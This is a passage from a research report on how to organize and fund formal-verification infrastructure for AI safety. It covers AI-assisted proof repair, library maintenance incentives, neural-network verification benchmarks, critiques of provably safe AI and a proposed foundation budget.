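Success rates also fall when several repairs have to fit together. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) deleted parts of proofs about multithreaded Rust programs, then gave AI agents 20 minutes per task to restore them. Agents filled 75–85% of single gaps, but completed only 29–47% of modules with all the selected proofs removed. A different model later filled five of the seven single gaps that no agent had filled, but completed only one of the seven unsolved modules.

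Maintenance is hardest when it changes the specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it much easier to get agents to write new specifications and proofs than to revise existing ones. When asked for a large redesign, agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers solved this by discarding the work and starting again with a more precise request, which took several attempts in three cases.

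Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, reports a more successful redesign. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. Its old proof assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, but a new feature made that false. OpenAI's Codex proposed a replacement invariant, that the collector records every pointer from an older object to a newer one, and repaired the proofs around it. Wang judged whether the new invariant was right, and does not claim that Codex made the work faster.

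These results suggest that AI lowers the cost of routine repair about as much as the cost of initial writing, but lowers the cost of redesign less. No study has yet compared repair with initial writing for the same agent on the same large artifact. Ribeiro and colleagues tested deleted proofs, not proofs broken by code changes, and Mandiga and Li used small models on short programs.

Someone still has to check that a repaired proof means what it used to. After Rocq accepted CertiGC's main theorem, an audit found that part of the specification still contained the old assumption, which would have excluded the programs the new feature was for. In the xv6 project, an early theorem about recovering from crashes was useless because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. The agents had recorded this assumption in a design document, but the researchers had not read the document in full.

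Updates raise the same problem for shared libraries. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that a new version can change definitions without breaking the build, and that users cannot keep re-auditing everything they depend on. Users need maintainers expert enough to explain what has changed. Staying on an old version avoids that risk but means missing corrections.

### What each incentive leaves undone

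Authorship credit encourages people to write new material, but it does much less to encourage repair, review and the merging of duplicates, because the credit goes to whoever wrote the original entry. The Archive's early record shows the result. In 2015, Blanchette and colleagues found that 106 of its 215 entries neither used another entry nor were used by one, and that five authors had written a third of all the lines.

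Isabelle's developers also maintain a separate set of library files designed for reuse. The most popular file had about twice as many users as the most popular entry in the Archive. This may be partly because the library is older and easier to add to, but its developers also had a direct interest in making the basics work well for everyone.

Salaries get people to do work that those seeking authorship neglect, such as the cleanup after Mathlib's port. However, engineers employed to improve a proof assistant are unlikely to know what counts as a safe voltage or an acceptable outage, so paying them is not enough to produce good specifications for other fields. Staff also have to follow their employer's priorities, and their work stops if the employer stops paying them.

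Contracts suit tasks with a clear end, such as a proof for a particular processor. The contractor has less reason to write documentation for strangers, answer their questions or repair the proof after the final payment. A buyer who wants this work has to specify it in the contract.

Companies that depend on a verified product will pay for repairs for as long as they use it. They also take specifications seriously, since a wrong message format would disrupt their own service. But they may keep those specifications private. They also leave gaps that customers don't ask them to fill, as with Everest's handshake proof and the missing link between Cedar's model and its Rust code.

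All four incentives reward reviewing shared specifications least, and it is a large job. To understand the main theorem about xv6, a reader has to trust about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions, plus a 21,000-line model of the RISC-V processor. RISC-V International, a foundation, had already adopted the processor model, so the researchers did not have to write it. They found and fixed a bug in it that could have let one processor core restore a memory mapping another had just deleted. This arrangement is promising because an organization with its own reasons to maintain a specification gets free scrutiny from people who use it in proofs.

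### Handovers with and without a successor

Some artifacts had someone ready to maintain them before their initial funding ended. Lean's developers founded Lean FRO while interest in Lean was still growing. Companies were already running HACL\* and EverParse when Project Everest wound down. When HACMS ended in 2017, a public research body still employed the seL4 team. Developers are still actively working on all four.

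Others had no successor, or one that was too weak. This group also includes seL4, because its foundation could not replace CSIRO's funding in 2021. Isabelle had no new host when Munich began to withdraw. Nobody was waiting to take over Everest's handshake proof or the Ivory language from HACMS.

In this group, seL4 and Isabelle survived, while Ivory dropped out of the later DARPA tools and the handshake proof remains unfinished. The two that survived had many outside users and a few experts who stayed with them through the gap. Ivory and the handshake proof had no comparable demand.

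Setting up a foundation in advance does not guarantee a smooth handover. seL4's foundation, for example, had too little income. A project can also survive without a successor, at least in the short term, as Isabelle has by continuing to publish releases.

These cases cannot show how much a successor improves the odds of survival. There are only a handful, and all became prominent enough for people to write about, whereas a library abandoned after its first grant may have left little trace. The cases also overlap. For example, Gerwin Klein co-founded the Archive, helped verify seL4 and has an interest in Proofcraft. Most importantly, a useful artifact attracts both users and successors, so it might have survived without a successor.

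ARIA's programme ends in late 2027 and Lean FRO's term ends in mid-2028, and neither has settled who will take over. These two cases will be better tests of whether early planning matters, and researchers can record now what each has arranged, before the outcome is known.

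## Which structure could supply which part of the AI safety infrastructure

The six layers of shared infrastructure need different kinds of organization because they differ in who uses them and how finished they are. Proof checkers and mathematics libraries already have maintainers and many users. World models and specifications of physical harm have few of either, and critics of provable safety argue that these parts matter most.

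### Proof checkers and mathematics libraries

Lean has several proof checkers, but there is no practical way yet to recheck the largest AI-written proofs, and Lean has no agreed funding after mid-2028. A permanent foundation suits Lean and its checkers because the work has no end date and the rival companies that rely on them have a reason to share the cost.

Mathlib mainly lacks reviewers. Its volunteers know the mathematics, so they are the right people to control the definitions. A long-term nonprofit with several donors could pay for the reviewing, as the Mathlib Initiative does now with one donor.

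### CSLib, a library for computer science

CSLib, a newer Lean library, covers topics outside Mathlib's scope, such as programs and protocols. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the library's two parts. One formalizes standard computer science, including algorithms and the logics used to write specifications. The other is Boole, a simple programming language inside Lean. The plan is for tools to translate Rust or C++ programs into Boole and generate the statements that must hold for each program to meet its specification. Lean would then prove them.

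Some of CSLib would help a grid operator directly. It defines bisimulation, a relation between two models in which each can match every step the other takes. If an engineer proves that a detailed model of a substation's switches is bisimilar to a simpler one, a verifier can work with the simpler one. CSLib can also count the steps in an algorithm. One example proves that merge sort needs at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons to sort n items. However, the programmer has to mark by hand which steps count, and a backup controller would need a limit in seconds rather than comparisons.

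In February 2026 the library held several kinds of automata and a few basic sorting and searching algorithms. Barrett and colleagues expected it to cover much of an undergraduate course by the end of the year, and to support the verification of a substantial real system by the end of 2027. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the shared definitions and automation meant to speed up this work. By May, *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026) was using the library to test how well software finds the existing theorems that a new proof needs.

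Company money suits CSLib because the library has obvious commercial uses. But CSLib is committed to human review of every contribution, with AI only advising, so it will probably run short of reviewers, as Mathlib did. A foundation could pay reviewers for both libraries.

### Modelling languages and specifications

Engineers have many modelling languages, but ARIA's common language is unfinished. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work at York on a framework for modelling random systems and a project led from Southampton and Strathclyde on a logic for verified machine learning. A government programme suits this stage because nobody knows which approach will work, and a funder can support many and accept several failures. Once a language has users, it needs a standards body that will outlast the programme.

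Most reusable specifications describe digital systems, such as encryption standards and processor instructions. Far fewer cover blackouts, collisions or dangerous pathogens. For these, the best model is RISC-V International, whose members maintain a processor specification because they need it themselves. Grid operators and their regulators could maintain a definition of a blackout in the same way. AI companies could help pay for this work but should not have the final say over the definition, because a looser definition of harm would make their products easier to certify.

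### Verified software and hardware

The software layer is fairly strong. seL4, CompCert and the most widely used parts of Project Everest already have maintainers, so public money is better spent on gaps that no customer is paying to fill, such as seL4's missing proofs for x86 servers.

Hardware verification is further behind. The xv6 proof, for example, relies on a description of the processor but does not show that any manufactured chip matches it. Only a few chip makers could prove that their chips match, so a large buyer such as a defence ministry is the most likely to get such a proof, by making it a condition of purchase.

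### How far neural-network verification has got

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual competition that provides the best public record of progress. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly showing that the property holds or that it fails, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The table shows some of the 2025 problems, with the sizes of the networks that entrants faced. Not every tool attempted every problem.

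| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one or more pixels leave the label unchanged |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The same, for tiny changes to any pixel |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Power balance, line loads, generator output and voltages stay within tolerance |
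| Checking learned certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid |
| Stabilizing a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the drone stable |

The photograph classifier is the largest network, but its property covers only small changes to particular images. The power-flow problem is closer to the running example, though it involves checking single predictions rather than how the grid changes over time. The last two rows are closest to the danger score V, but they involve at most six inputs, while a national grid has thousands of changing quantities.

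None of this comes close to verifying a modern language model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the plan is to verify a model's outputs against a world model rather than verify its internals.

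The competition has given the field common file formats. Version 2.0 of the specification format was announced on *vnn-list*, the competition's mailing list, in December 2025. The older format could not express the trigonometry in the power-flow problem, so the problem's designers built the safety check into the network.

Two gaps remain for anyone who wants shared infrastructure. The competition requires a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which the organizers check, but it doesn't require a checkable proof from a tool that reports that a property holds. The team behind one entrant, SobolBox, describes its tool's "holds" answers as unsound. Each of the top five tools also either is closed-source or needs commercial software for at least some problems. An FRO could build an open certificate format and a small verified checker within a few years, then hand both to the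 foundation that looks after the proof checkers. The competition, run mostly by academics, can keep comparing the tools that search for proofs.

### The case that proofs are not what is missing

Organizing proof work better may not make anyone much safer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof can guarantee how software behaves but not what happens in the physical world as a result. Engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk in an analysis Dickson cites. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

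Dickson thinks the most worrying AI threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough, or easily confirm that a machine matches the one the proof describes.

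An error in CSLib's white paper shows that specifications are difficult even for tiny programs. A caption describes a Boole program as adding the first n positive integers, but the program adds the integers from 0 to n − 1, and its specification gives the matching total, n(n − 1)/2. For n = 3, the program returns 3, while the first three positive integers add up to 6. Lean can prove that the program meets its specification, but that proof doesn't reveal the mismatch with the caption.

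Later critics extended the argument. Hatfield-Dodds says that the guaranteed safe AI framework moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are theoretical as well as practical, partly because some forms of self-verification are computationally intractable. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it is less damaging than it sounds. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who wrote an early provable-safety paper with Max Tegmark, answers similar points by saying that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

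### What defenders reply

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a cautious model can still be correct. For example, a model might predict that a transformer will stay below 50 degrees, rather than that it will reach exactly 43. If it does stay below 50, a controller proved safe for every temperature in that range is safe, and nobody has to measure the starting conditions perfectly.

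It is hard to show that the claim holds often enough. Suppose an operator runs the world model alongside the real grid for a year, and the grid stays within the predicted range in all 31.5 million one-second steps. If errors are independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 10 million per step. The limit of one blackout in 100,000 years required a rate of about 3 in ten trillion, some 300,000 times lower. The operator would have to make up the difference with physical arguments, wide safety margins and a backup controller. A monitor would still be useful because the guarantee holds only inside the world model, though Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

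Defenders have responded on viruses by narrowing the question. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would miss other dangers, such as a gene for a toxin. Omohundro's proposal requires no proof about biology. A DNA synthesizer would make only sequences that a safety board had approved and digitally signed, and the proof would cover the machine's refusal to make anything else. That is a realistic target for verification, but it leaves the board to judge which sequences are safe.

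Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates use well-understood problems to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that securing power grids, water supplies and computer networks would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. One commenter pointed out to Omohundro that an unaligned AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Protecting existing systems is therefore worthwhile, but it does not control a highly capable AI.

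Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, which critics have yet to see. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as Dickson expected. He doubted that AI would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence, and there is less evidence of progress on those. ARIA also dropped the industrial competition that would have tested world models in practice.

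### What the objection means for funders

The objection is weakest for purely digital targets, so funders can pay for those proofs now. The specification for a login system or a message parser is short compared with a model of human biology, and Dickson supports verifying the code that runs power plants.

For physical systems, more of the money should go to people who know what can go wrong, such as grid engineers who can supply data and set safe ranges, and reviewers who can look for gaps in a specification. A funder could also offer a bounty for finding an outcome that satisfies the specification but that the operator would consider a disaster. Proof engineers would come later, once the model had predicted the real system's behaviour for long enough to justify their work.

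### Two attempts to organize the work

The largest concrete proposal is Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* (Institute for Progress, 2025). It calls for an FRO to use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used C and C++ code into Rust before 2030. Rust's compiler rules out most memory errors, and the language's stricter rules make later verification easier. The FRO would cost $100 million over five years, or about a dollar a line, with the US government paying $50–75 million and industry 30–40%. Bradley and Sastry preferred an FRO to another DARPA programme because an FRO could attract private money and change direction as AI improved.

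*The Great Refactor*, the Institute for Progress's proposal to translate C code into Rust, estimates savings of $2 billion, but its other figures imply about one vulnerability per thousand lines of code, which may be too many for well-tested libraries. The institute is still advertising for people to build the project. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of a magazine article, lists raising the project's $100 million as a remaining challenge. Anthropic and Theorem have tackled part of the same problem by proving the absence of memory errors in existing code.

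Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit headed by Evan Miyazono, set out to find people and money for particular projects. According to *Announcing Atlas Computing*, these included AI tools that turn old code or ordinary language into specifications. Atlas Computing also drafted a proposal for an FRO on forecasting toxicity, but soon gave it lower priority. It found support for AI-assisted verification in several US agencies and thought the main obstacle was a shortage of trained people. Miyazono then became a research fellow at Convergent Research. He told supporters in an update that the verification work made more sense at the scale of an FRO.

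Atlas's income has been far below that scale. The nine largest contributions on Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* page total about $2 million, enough for ten person-years at the $200,000 a year assumed throughout. They include $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences. According to the Schmidt Sciences page on Miyazono, this money supports a tool for generating and checking specifications. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* records another $100,000 for developing proposals.

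In February 2026, Atlas Computing announced a new strategy of setting up organizations to work on neglected problems in AI resilience (Miyazono 2026, *Atlas Computing updates*). It was still recruiting and raising money, and was sharing its budget with funders but not with the public. Atlas has also contributed to CSLib through Alexandre Rademaker, an Atlas affiliate who is one of the library's two technical leads.

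### A combined design

Each structure has a weakness that another could cover, so they could be combined. For example, a government could pay an FRO of 25 people for five years to build the missing specifications, certificate tools and an initial world model of a power grid. At $5 million a year for staff and $2 million a year for computing, this would cost $35 million. A foundation would hire its first maintainers two years before the FRO closed, so that they could learn the work from the FRO's staff.

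The table gives a rough yearly budget for the foundation at full size. It assumes that the foundation takes over Lean's current team of 20 and that administration uses 9% of income, as it did for seL4 at the Linux Foundation. The other staff numbers are guesses.

| Work | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant and checkers | 20 | $4.0 million |
| Reviewing for the mathematics and computer science libraries | 8 | $1.6 million |
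| Specifications and world models | 12 | $2.4 million |
| Verified software | 6 | $1.2 million |
| Neural-network certificates | 4 | $0.8 million |
| Computing for AI proof repair | – | $1.0 million |
| Outside audits and attacks | – | $1.0 million |
| Administration | – | $1.2 million |
| **Total** | **50** | **$13.2 million** |

Ten AI and cloud companies could each pay $1 million a year, with the government covering the remaining $3.2 million. As a smaller precedent, the Rust Foundation (2026) announced that OpenAI would contribute $600,000 in total, partly to support the Rust language's maintainers. To make the income dependable, companies could sign five-year commitments, or a regulator could charge a fee for every system it certifies. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $330 million to provide the same annual income.

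The regulator also has to create demand. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the US bans drugs without them. If the critics are right about world models, nobody could comply, and the rule would ban artificial general intelligence completely. A grid regulator could start modestly by accepting a proved limit on blackouts in place of some existing tests, as aviation authorities have done with CompCert.

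### Testing the design

**Capture by a funder.** Each company would supply under 8% of the income. If three left at once, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the gap for more than four years. Decisions are harder to protect from funders' influence. Five of the six founding members of CSLib's steering committee work for Amazon or Google DeepMind, although the maintainers run the library day to day under Fabrizio Montesi, the only member with no tie to either company. The Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence* explains that a small group of project members decides which maintainers to fund. The new foundation could use the same arrangement for its tools. For decisions about specifications, operators, regulators and the public would also need votes, and the companies whose systems will be judged against those specifications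 would have none.

If the FRO finishes and no regulator accepts its certificates, companies would probably keep paying for Lean and for the software they use, but they would have little reason to maintain a model of a power grid. The government's $3.2 million matches the combined cost of specifications and certificates, so it could be reserved for them, but funding them wouldn't make anyone use them. A better protection is to hire nobody until one grid operator and its regulator have agreed in writing which tests a certificate could replace, so that the government saves $35 million if none will agree.

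**Rapid change in AI.** A five-year plan written in 2026 will be wrong about what AI can do. The FRO could choose its targets every few months, as ARIA's cybersecurity teams do, and release something usable each time in case the project ends early. If AI halved the staff needed for the proof assistant, verified software and certificates, the foundation's budget would fall to about $9.9 million. Any further reduction would require cutting library review or the work on specifications and world models, which the critics think is the real difficulty. The design offers no good way to deal with dangerous AI systems that arrive before the FRO has built anything useful.

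### Regenerating libraries on demand

A more radical view is that AI will soon make most of this foundation unnecessary. Each project could have an AI system write the definitions and proofs it needs, then discard them after use, so nobody would have to maintain a shared library for decades.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The sphere-packing and xv6 teams both found it easier to start again with AI's help than to revise existing work. Ordinary software is moving the same way. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* discusses the rapid AI rewrite of Bun in Rust, a 535,496-line program whose creator had thought a rewrite would take a small team a full year. Private, disposable libraries would also avoid review queues and version conflicts, and no donor could capture them.

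This view may well turn out to be right for proofs, but people still have to read the definitions. Suppose 100 organizations each generate their own 5,000 lines of definitions for a power grid. Reviewers then have 500,000 lines to read instead of 5,000, and a mistake that one organization finds doesn't get fixed for the other 99. If the same AI model wrote all 100 versions, many might contain the same mistake.

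If AI can easily regenerate proofs, the foundation could store, for each verified system, only the specification, the world model and the reasons behind them.
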